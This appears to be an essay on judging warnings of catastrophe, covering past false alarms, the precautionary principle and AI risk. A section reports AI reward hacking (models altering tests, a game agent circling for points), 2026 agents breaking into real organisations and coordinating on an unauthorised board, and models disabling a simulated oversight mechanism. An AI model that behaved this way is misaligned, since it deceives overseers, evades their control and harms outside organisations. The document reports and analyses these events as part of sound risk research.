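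The test also leaves out every alarm that regulators ignored. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, and ten of the authors withdrew their support in 2004, but by then many British parents had refused the vaccine. Most people would call that a harmful false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner classify it as an "unregulated alarm" because no authority restricted the vaccine.

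The share of false alarms also depends on how the unsettled cases turn out. If there were 30 real risks and 30 unsettled cases alongside the 4 false alarms, false alarms would make up 4 of the 34 settled cases, or 12%. If regulators had acted on all the unsettled cases and half eventually proved harmless, the share would rise to 19 of 64, or 30%. Such cases will probably settle slowly, because it is very hard to certify that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner were writing, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category.

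Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, made a harsher criticism of the journal article that first reported the count, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox objected that the article labels highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating cautious upper limits as true values and ambiguous statistical links as causes. Rules like these could classify a non-existent risk as real, which would explain why so few false alarms turned up. The 2013 chapter has a similar weakness. It defends America's halt to building nuclear power stations partly on the grounds that nuclear electricity was expensive, which has nothing to do with whether the fear of accidents was justified. Other verdicts look sound. Acid rain, which critics had dismissed as a scare, did damage sensitive mountain forests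 in the eastern United States.

Choosing the cases without regard to how they turned out would be fairer. The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to this in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) by taking 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that the researcher Edward Lawless had listed in a 1977 book. According to Resources' review of the same title, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, so 42% were false alarms. That is more than nine times Hansen and Tickner's figure, although Mazur's book was one of the works that supplied most of their cases. Much of the gap must come from what each study counted.

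With only 31 cases, the true share of valid warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Mazur's sample included only warnings that had become public controversies, not the ones that editors threw away, so the result doesn't show that a stranger's warning has an even chance of being right. All the cases concerned health risks from technology, so they are a poor guide to the probability of extinction.

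Acting on a warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new flu that resembled the deadly strain of 1918, and one died. Epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested an eleven-year cycle, with the next due in 1977. The government set aside $135 million for vaccine and inoculated 40 million people before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. Assuming vaccination would have prevented all the costs of a similar pandemic, the programme was worth the money if the chance of one was above about 3.5%.

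That sum leaves out the people the vaccine harmed, some of whom died. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee never really discussed this in its meeting, and the official in charge thought distribution would take too long. Storing the vaccine would have kept much of the protection without injecting anyone unnecessarily.

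### Asteroids, burning air, ozone and grey goo

Few scientists worried about asteroids before 1980. That year Luis Alvarez, Walter Alvarez and colleagues reported that a thin layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out contains far more of the metal iridium than ordinary rock, as asteroid debris would. People who proposed looking for the next asteroid still faced ridicule, which astronomers called the "giggle factor". In 1991 geologists identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico, about 180 kilometres wide. In July 1994 astronomers all over the world watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth.

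In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and in 2011 it announced that it had done so. The search began with an embarrassing false alarm in March 1998, when an astronomer announced that a newly found asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028. Within about a day, colleagues found the asteroid in old photographs and ruled out the impact. In response, astronomers agreed to check such results before announcing them, and they carried on searching.

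Looking for asteroids was cheap, and doubters had seen an impact with their own eyes. The physicists who wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere had neither advantage. Edward Teller raised the question at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, and Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it couldn't happen. The worry was that the heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat the air next to them. The reaction could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than the air lost energy by radiation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller (1946), in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, concluded that at every temperature $T$

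$$P_{\text{fusion}}(T)<P_{\text{radiated}}(T)$$

so the reaction would die out. They based this on assumptions that favoured ignition, but still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experiments behind it. Their report also came a year after the first test, so it shows less about what the physicists knew beforehand than people sometimes suppose.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares this success with a failure. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. So a calculation by excellent physicists is good evidence, but it shouldn't reduce anyone's credence in a disaster to zero.

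The ozone warning also began with a calculation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs were so stable that they would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, which protects living things from that light:

$$\mathrm{Cl+O_3\rightarrow ClO+O_2},\qquad \mathrm{ClO+O\rightarrow Cl+O_2}$$

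The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The chairman of DuPont, which made CFCs, reportedly called the theory "a science fiction tale". But chemists could measure these reactions in a laboratory and look for the products in the stratosphere. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had seen a clear loss of ozone.

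The warning then appeared to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that over 16% of ozone would eventually be lost, but by 1984 its estimate was only 2–4%. A year later Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. The original theory hadn't predicted this because it left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds. Governments agreed to cut CFCs in September 1987, while scientists were still confirming that chlorine had caused the hole. Molina and Rowland had identified the right cause, but they were wrong about where the damage would appear and how fast.

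The warning about self-replicating nanotechnology has held up worst. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine that could build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, there would be about 69 billion machines after ten hours, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if they found enough material. This scenario became known as "grey goo". The computer scientist Bill Joy brought it to a much larger audience in Wired magazine in 2000.

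Drexler's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that such a machine can exist and can feed on almost anything. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to put atoms in place one by one. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that manufacturing does not require self-replicating machines and that a runaway accident was therefore unlikely. The same year, a report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no sign that such machines were coming in the foreseeable future, and focused instead on ordinary nanoparticles that people might inhale. Grey goo would not count as a false alarm under Hansen and Tickner's test, because no one has proved it impossible and regulators never acted on it, but it would still be hard to justify giving it much credence.

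### Nordmann's objection to "if and then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) identified a general mistake in this kind of debate. Someone guesses that a technology might become possible and says that it would then cause a grave problem, and people start discussing the problem as though it were on its way. For example, if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. That is a fair question, but it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is an accomplice to murder now. Nordmann also thought that ethical attention was scarce and that discussing imaginary futures took it away from technologies that people were already building.

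Suppose there is a 2% chance that anyone will build a machine that can make copies of itself from ordinary matter, and a 90% chance of catastrophe if someone does. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then 1.8%, but a listener who forgets that the 90% applies only if the machine is built will think the chance is 90%.

Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that refusing to discuss speculative scenarios could leave people unprepared for important ones. Nordmann's criticism also does not show that the guess in the first half of an if-then argument is wrong. The physicists at Berkeley in 1942 could agree that everybody would die if the air caught fire, and they spent their time working out whether it could. The assumptions in the AI argument deserve the same scrutiny, although the first, that AI systems will become extremely powerful, looks much less like a guess than it did in 2007.

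### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, scientists warned about "mirror" bacteria, and it is too early to know whether they were right. Many molecules in living things can take left-handed or right-handed forms, like gloves, but life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might leave it alone. No one has made such a bacterium, and in Think Global Health, two of the scientists behind the warning estimated that the technology was 10 to 30 years away.

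A 1992 letter to the journal Science, quoted in James Smith's *Opening remarks* to a workshop (2025), warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". Hardly anyone followed this up for three decades. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Stephen Ornes, 2026) describes a 2019 meeting at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended mirror bacteria to the US National Science Foundation as an exciting project to fund. John Glass, one of the biologists, recalls that nobody in the room was an immunologist or an infectious disease specialist, so the experts' earlier silence was very weak evidence of safety.

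The biologist Kevin Esvelt looked into the dangers of mirror cells, and in February 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman then asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists to find the flaw, and none could. Through late 2023 and early 2024, a larger group tried to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence, and several members who had hoped to build them became convinced that nobody should. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first saw no problem because the body can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that immune cells must detect an invader before antibody production begins.

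People gave up their own research because of the warning, which counts in its favour. Scientists who campaign against a rival's project have something to gain, but Glass had spent much of 20 years on this kind of work. There is also reason to discount the agreement a little, because a group that searches for catastrophes is likely to find some that aren't real. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had been looking for catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, paid for Esvelt's early research and now helps to fund the main organisation behind the warning.

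Other scientists remain unconvinced. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage". He told Ornes that the danger ranks at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Others note that some sugars already occur in both mirror-image forms, even in germs, and that the immune system recognises both. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules, considers a mirror organism far beyond present science and fears that a broad ban would stop useful medical research. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a September 2025 workshop and does not present a consensus. One participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking.

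UNESCO has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and several foundations have refused to fund research leading to them. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the people who warned about mirror bacteria don't believe anyone is now trying to make them. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists may have found a way to detect mirror life. The warning met much less ridicule than the one about AI, perhaps because heeding it means giving up something that nobody yet sells.

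### AI warnings that came true

Some behaviours that AI researchers warned about have since appeared. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, described how a system might earn its reward without doing its job. For example, a cleaning robot that gets points for seeing no mess could switch off its camera. Later that year OpenAI reported that a program playing a boat-racing game had stopped racing and was circling a lagoon, where it hit the same targets repeatedly and scored about 20% more than human players. By 2020 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had collected about 60 such examples. Large language models now sometimes alter a test instead of solving the problem.

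The prediction was less daring than it may sound, because examples of the problem already existed. In 1994 Karl Sims used simulated evolution to try to produce fast-moving creatures, and some grew tall and fell over. The researchers were right that the problem would persist as systems became more capable, but that is far from showing that it leads to catastrophe.

The events of 2026 more closely resembled the warnings about loss of control. METR's August 2026 investigation of the attack on Hugging Face found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their unauthorised board. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. If so, this was another case of gaming an objective, with real damage to an outside organisation. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably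 responsible until about a week after the attack ended. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April.

Both companies paused some of their work afterwards. The incidents are evidence that capable agents will cross boundaries their developers meant them to respect, and that developers can be slow to notice. They are weaker evidence that AI systems will try to gain lasting power. People had asked the agents to attack computers in hacking tests, and the agents attacked the wrong ones. The companies were also able to stop them.

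### AI warnings that have not come true

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2, but people later used more capable models for all three purposes. Acting on it did little harm, since it delayed the full release by only nine months.

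Another warning is that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested part of this warning in a randomised trial. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks related to work with viruses. Four of the 77 people who could use the internet and mid-2025 AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could use only the internet.

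The trial did not show the large difference that some people expected from AI, but it had so few successes that it could easily have missed one. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of producing a statistically significant result. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with both no help and a good deal of help. The trial also cannot show what the stronger models of 2026 would do.

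Researchers have also seriously criticized the evidence that AI systems scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue their own aims. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare this evidence with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Nim seemed to be making sentences in sign language until his own researchers studied the videos and found that he was largely copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming similarly relies on too many striking anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, and tends to describe a program's output in terms of wants and beliefs. They recommend better experiments and don't claim that AI systems cannot scheme.

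The criticism from Summerfield and colleagues fits the experiment in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, because the researchers had told those models to reach a goal "at all costs". It fits the 2026 break-ins less well, because nobody staged them to see whether a model would misbehave, and the victims were real. But METR's account of what the agents were trying to find out is an inference about motives, and Summerfield and colleagues would want to know what other explanations METR had ruled out.

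### Whether old false alarms discredit new warnings

Scott Alexander argues in an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) that people who say an eventual danger might arrive now have not made a failed prediction if it doesn't. He is replying to sceptics, who often point out that people have called AI dangerous before and nothing happened. In his example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug might not be safe, but the patient takes it and comes to no harm. The doctor warns him again at 250 mg and 500 mg, and he is fine both times. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

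He is mostly right, but each safe dose should still change the doctor's mind a little. Suppose she starts out 20% confident that the drug is harmless at any dose. She spreads the other 80% equally over five increases in dose, so each has a 16% chance of being the one that kills.

| Safe increases so far | Credence that the drug is harmless | Chance that the next increase kills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 16% |
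| 1 | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 29% | 24% |
| 3 | 38% | 31% |
| 4 | 56% | 44% |
| 5 | 100% | None |

With each safe increase, the probability that the doctor was wrong about the drug rises, and so does the risk from the next dose. After four, she should think it more likely than not that she was wrong, but the next dose is the most dangerous so far. A patient who notices only that her warnings have not come true will take that dose.

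In the last row, five safe increases prove the doctor wrong because she said in advance where the danger might lie. Someone who only says that a disaster will come eventually can never be proved wrong, and gives listeners no evidence for revising their views. People who warn about AI should therefore say which capabilities they expect to be dangerous and how surprised they would be if nothing happened. They should also be judged by their exact wording. OpenAI said in 2019 that people might misuse GPT-2, and a year without apparent misuse counts only slightly against that claim. If OpenAI had said that people certainly would misuse it, it would have deserved less trust the next time.

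### What separated good warnings from bad ones

In these cases, how strange a warning sounded was a poor guide to whether it was right. Ozone loss turned out to be real, though it sounded like science fiction to DuPont's chairman. Another flu epidemic seemed quite plausible but never came. Publicity was also a poor guide. According to Resources, Mazur found that warnings with unusually heavy promotion were as likely to be valid as the rest.

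Among the 31 past warnings studied, valid ones came more often from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, and false ones from government officials or campaign groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they didn't appear amid other scares. One exception is Rachel Carson, who wrote about the pesticide DDT as a journalist, soon after several other health alarms, and was right about the damage to wildlife. With only 31 cases, these patterns may also be partly luck. Warnings about AI fit them only in part. Many come from respected researchers, but they appear among many other alarms about AI, some of them from companies with products to sell.

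It also helped when people could check the steps of the argument using what they already knew. Chemists could measure how chlorine reacts with ozone. The swine flu forecast relied partly on a cycle that officials had inferred from three epidemics. Grey goo depended on a machine that no one knew how to design, so people could test little except the multiplication. A warning that is easy to check can still be wrong, as the atmosphere calculation shows, but people can find out sooner. The AI argument is in between, because researchers can look for unintended aims in today's systems but can't yet test whether much more capable ones would hide them.

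The best-handled warnings also had people trying hard to refute them. Bethe tried to refute the warning that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and Relman's colleagues did the same with the warning about mirror life. In the swine flu case, the official in charge was eager to act at once, and the main alternative was not properly considered.

### How hindsight shapes the lists

People who know how something turned out tend to think they would have predicted it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who weren't told the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34%. Those who were told that the British won put it at 57%, although he had asked them to judge only from the rest of the account. According to edie, the European Environment Agency tried to guard against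 this tendency by asking its authors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times".

That advice came too late to affect which cases the agency had chosen. Suppose people give 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are true, and at least one warning comes before every disaster. A historian who starts from the disasters will find an ignored warning every time, from asbestos to the Challenger launch, and may conclude that officials should listen more. An official who receives the warnings as they come in will find that 95% of them are false. Both have the facts right, but somebody hearing about AI today is in the official's position.

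A good warning can also look like a false alarm in hindsight, because the disaster it helped prevent never happened. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairing computers before 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong. The repairs may have worked, but some countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. That comparison is imperfect, since those countries used a lot of software that people elsewhere had already repaired.

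## What the precautionary principle requires

A minister warned about an AI risk has to respond before anyone knows whether the warning will turn out like the one about ozone or the one about swine flu. The best-known advice for people in that position is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proven that a serious harm will occur. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner opens *A core precautionary principle* (2006) by complaining that people applaud the principle although nobody is quite sure what it means.

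### Weak and strong versions

Most versions of the precautionary principle have three parts. A harm condition specifies how bad the possible damage must be, a knowledge condition specifies how much evidence is needed, and a remedy specifies what people should do. For example, a council might decide that if a new playground surface could seriously injure children, and one competent study suggests that it does, the council will stop buying it until someone tests it further. Changing any part produces a different rule, so two people can both support the principle and disagree about nearly every case.

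The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Principle 15 rules out little beyond that, so a government that accepts it can still refuse to act because a measure is too expensive or the evidence is too thin. It also covers only the environment, so applying it to AI extends it beyond its stated scope.

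In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stronger version of the principle. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, quotes it in a post about AI. Under this version, any threat of harm to health or the environment calls for precautions, even if scientists haven't fully established cause and effect. The "proponent of the activity, rather than the public" has the burden of proof, so the proponent loses if the evidence stays inconclusive. For example, a company that wants to run a factory beside a marsh has to show that it is safe, whereas before Wingspread, officials who wanted to stop the factory usually had to show that it was dangerous.

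Both arrangements are common. A company must produce evidence from trials before selling a new medicine, and patients accept the delay, but a company selling a new umbrella faces no such requirement. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the European Union's AI Act as precautionary and say that the United States prefers to regulate after harm has occurred.

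Ethics Unwrapped doubts that the principle can help with AI, partly because experts disagree so strongly that the knowledge condition may not be met. But the principle is meant for cases in which scientists are unsure, and experts usually disagree in such cases. A version that required consensus would be useless until experts agreed. Some minimum of support for a risk is still necessary, because otherwise anyone could trigger the principle by making one up, and deciding on that minimum is a separate problem.

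### One decision under three rules

Suppose a government can either restrict a new technology or let it proceed. Restricting it costs £20 billion whether or not the technology is dangerous. Letting it proceed costs £1,000 billion if the technology is dangerous and nothing if it is safe. Assume for now that the restriction removes the danger completely.

| | Technology is dangerous | Technology is safe | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
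|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Proceed | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 980 |

If the probability of danger is $p$, proceeding has an expected loss of $1{,}000p$. A government that goes by expected value should therefore restrict the technology if $p$ is above 2%.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It favours restriction, because restriction's worst outcome is a loss of 20, compared with 1,000 without it. The last column is for a related rule, minimax regret, which chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much more the government loses than it would have lost if it had known the truth beforehand. This rule also favours restriction.

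Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses $p$, the chance of danger. If that chance were one in a million, proceeding would have an expected cost of £1 million, yet both rules would still require the government to spend £20 billion to avoid it. The two rules can recommend different things when restriction is more expensive. If restriction cost £600 billion, maximin would still favour it, but minimax regret would not, because restricting a safe technology would waste £600 billion, while letting a dangerous one proceed would cost only £400 billion more than restricting it.

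Few real measures remove a danger completely. Let $C$ be the cost of a measure, $L$ the loss if the harm happens, and $e$ the share of the risk that the measure removes. The expected cost is $pL$ without the measure and $C+p(1-e)L$ with it, so the measure is worth taking when $p$ is above

$$p^*=\frac{C}{eL}$$

With $C=20$, $L=1{,}000$ and $e=1$, the threshold is the same 2% as before. If the measure removes only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 20%. If it removes a fiftieth, the government would have to be certain of the danger for the measure just to break even. Whether the chance of catastrophe is 3% or 10% can therefore matter less than how much of the risk a proposed law would remove.

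Maximin also gives a strange result when protection is incomplete. If the catastrophe can still happen after the government restricts the technology, the worst outcome of restricting is a loss of 1,020, compared with 1,000 for proceeding, so under maximin the government should proceed. By the same reasoning, nobody should buy a smoke detector that might fail, because the worst outcome is losing both the house and the money spent on the detector.

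### When precaution has its own dangers

Restriction might also cause a catastrophe. A government that banned advanced AI might lack the tools to design a vaccine in time during a terrible pandemic. Suppose this would bring the total harm from restricting to 1,000, equal to the harm in the worst outcome of proceeding. Maximin would then favour neither option. If an analyst revised the total for restricting to 990, maximin would favour restriction, and at 1,010 it would favour proceeding, however unlikely either disaster was.

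Expected value still gives an answer. If $q$ is the chance that restriction leads to its own catastrophe, the government should restrict when

$$p>0.02+0.98q$$

so the threshold is about 3% if $q$ is 1%, and about 7% if $q$ is 5%. But the government now needs two probabilities, and it may have no good evidence for either.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein bases his best-known objection on this problem. He argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle are paralysing because they forbid every option. Under the Wingspread rule, for example, AI developers must prove that AI is safe, because developing it threatens people's health. But banning AI also threatens people's health, by delaying new medicines, so whoever proposes a ban must prove that the ban is safe. Neither side can do so, and doing nothing doesn't solve the problem because it lets development continue. According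 to Ethics Unwrapped, Sunstein thinks people overlook the dangers of precaution partly because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and partly because they assume that natural things are safer than new ones, even though some natural things, such as tobacco, are harmful.

Sunstein's objection holds for rules that almost any activity would trigger, but not for the Rio version, which doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. It is also weaker when one harm is far worse than the other. If a pause delayed new medicines, many people would die, but not everyone, so a rule that applied only to threats of extinction might forbid reckless development without forbidding a pause. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes.

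Gardiner would use maximin only under certain conditions, three of which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. Imagine a hiker who finds a mushroom that she can't identify and has a cheese sandwich in her bag. She has no reliable probability that the mushroom is poisonous. She would gain little by eating it, because she already has enough food. The mushroom could kill her, which she can't accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, and mushroom poisoning is. So she should eat the sandwich without trying to calculate anything. If she were starving and had no sandwich, maximin would be a bad rule, because refusing the mushroom could kill her too.

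A ban on advanced AI meets some of these conditions. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of extinction, and extinction is unacceptable. People dispute whether the threat is realistic. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because somebody with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what AI could add to medicine. Milder measures, such as making companies report accidents, would require people to give up much less, but they don't guarantee safety.

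Other philosophers doubt that precaution comes down to a single rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies to Gardiner that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than his principle does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. That seems plausible, since a captain in fog may slow down, post a lookout and keep well away from the rocks, and it would be odd to ask which of these is the strongest form of caution.

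*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases the precautionary principle on an aversion to risk instead of an aversion to unknown probabilities, and allows people to give the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else. For example, a government might count the chance of the worst outcome three times over, which would lower the threshold in the original table from 2% to about 0.7%. If research showed that the probability was exactly 1%, people who were cautious only because it was unknown should relax, but people who were cautious because the worst case is so bad would still want protection.

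Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) contains the most useful reply to Sunstein. Steel requires precautions to be proportional, meaning that stronger measures need a more plausible or more serious threat. He also requires consistency, meaning that a version of the principle cannot justify a measure that the same version would forbid. If several measures pass, he prefers the cheaper ones. Suppose an official wants to act on any scientifically plausible threat of catastrophe, and proposes to enforce a worldwide ban on AI by bombing data centres. The bombing could plausibly start a nuclear war, so her own rule forbids it. She must either demand more evidence of a threat before acting or choose a milder measure. A duty to report accidents would pass, because it is hard to see how it could cause a catastrophe.

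Steel's requirements remove the paralysis but will disappoint people who hoped the principle would settle the argument. Officials still have to judge which disasters are plausible on each side, and in practice the requirements tend to favour moderate measures.

### One system at a time

Even a consistent version of the precautionary principle can give two answers to the same question, depending on whether officials apply it to one decision or to a whole series. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, pointed this out in a 2025 reply to *AI Survival Stories*, using an argument by Johanna Thoma.

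Suppose the principle forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each new AI system adds 0.01%. A regulator who considers the systems one by one will approve all of them. After 200 approvals, the total risk is nearly 2%, so a regulator who considered the whole series together would have rejected it. The limit is also likely to be vague, so no single system ever seems to cross it.

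Expected value mostly avoids this difficulty, because small risks add up. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, each system adds 0.1 units of expected harm, and 200 of them add about 20. The regulator can compare that harm with the benefits one system at a time or all at once and reach much the same answer. She could also set a limit on total risk and count each approval against it, as fisheries agencies do with catches, but she would have to measure very small risks.

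Vredenburgh thinks politicians will probably take the narrow view, as they have with climate change, and keep approving systems. Cappelen and his co-authors thought an accident was more likely than calm reflection to lead to a ban, and she agrees. But the accident would have to be bad enough to change people's minds without killing them all. A regulator who kept the rules loose in the hope of such an accident would also be using its victims as a mere means of protecting everyone else.

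Accidents may also come too late if the danger builds up gradually, as in gradual disempowerment. Vredenburgh compares this with banking. Over decades, banks reduced their cash reserves, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so nothing happened to prompt stricter rules. Then reserves fell past a tipping point and the whole system became fragile. Central banks now run stress tests to work out how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. She would like similar tests for societies that depend on AI, although nobody yet knows how to measure that kind of fragility.

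### "Big bang, low bar"

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, offers a slogan for the idea that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks scientists and journalists often forget this and need a phrase as handy as "correlation is not causation" to remind them.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed after a freezing night. Six months earlier Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned his managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. A NASA official said he was appalled, and another asked,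 "When do you want me to launch—next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle on any given flight at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions eventually ended in disaster, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

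A short delay would have cost NASA little, and waiting for warmer weather would have removed most of that danger. In the threshold formula, $C$ was small and $e$ was close to 1, so even a modest chance of losing seven lives was a good reason to wait. The slogan mentions only $L$, the size of the bang. If $L$ rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.2%, as Price would expect. But it rises again if the measure is very expensive or doesn't work.

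Price acknowledges other differences between Challenger and AI. Boisjoly's team had designed the part they expected to fail, and nobody is about to launch artificial general intelligence. NASA also had people whose job was to assess the engineers' advice, though they did it badly. Because no comparable institutions exist for AI, he thinks this responsibility falls for now on anyone with influence over the debate, including scientific journals.

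Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. Price treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the whole species. A one in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, not counting people not yet born. Most governments would fund research into a danger of that size, but few would shut down an industry over it. Such a low threshold therefore makes most sense for deciding which dangers to examine.

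### The dispute over Nature's editorial

In June 2023 Nature published *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the editorial that prompted Price's article. It objects to talk of extinction for two reasons. Such talk encourages countries to race to build powerful AI, which helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leaves others out.

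Price objects that the editorial dismisses the worry as "fearmongering" without anything like the expertise needed to rule it out, and he calls its tone "little short of reckless". Some leading researchers, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, share the worry. Price argues that anyone who wants to set the threat aside needs an extremely strong case, because ignoring a real threat of extinction would be so much worse than studying an imaginary one.

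He applies this to expert sceptics too, asking whether they have allowed for the chance that they are wrong. Suppose a sceptic's analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, but she admits a 1% chance that the analysis is badly mistaken and the risk is really 1%. Her overall estimate should then be at least 1 in 10,000, about 100,000 times the figure from her analysis.

Price has the stronger argument about whether the danger is real. Nature's two reasons concern the effects of talking about extinction, and both could be correct even if extinction were likely. For the same reason, Price hasn't refuted them. If warnings do encourage an arms race, people who believe the warnings have the most reason to worry about how they deliver them.

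Price answers two objections. The first is that engineers had objective probabilities for Challenger, while nobody has them for AI. He replies that this is a difference of degree, since NASA had no large trials to rely on either, and that people who have to choose must work with rough expert judgements. The second is that his principle would let anyone forbid anything by describing a big enough disaster. He accepts that this can be a problem for tiny probabilities, but says the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. Both answers depend on giving some weight to experts' estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to do when a government wants to use them to justify restricting people.

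### Who has to prove what

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, because they consider it a basic principle of liberal democracy that governments shouldn't take away people's freedom over a disputed belief that a reasonable person could reject. They would demand less justification for spending public money on defences than for requiring a licence to develop a model.

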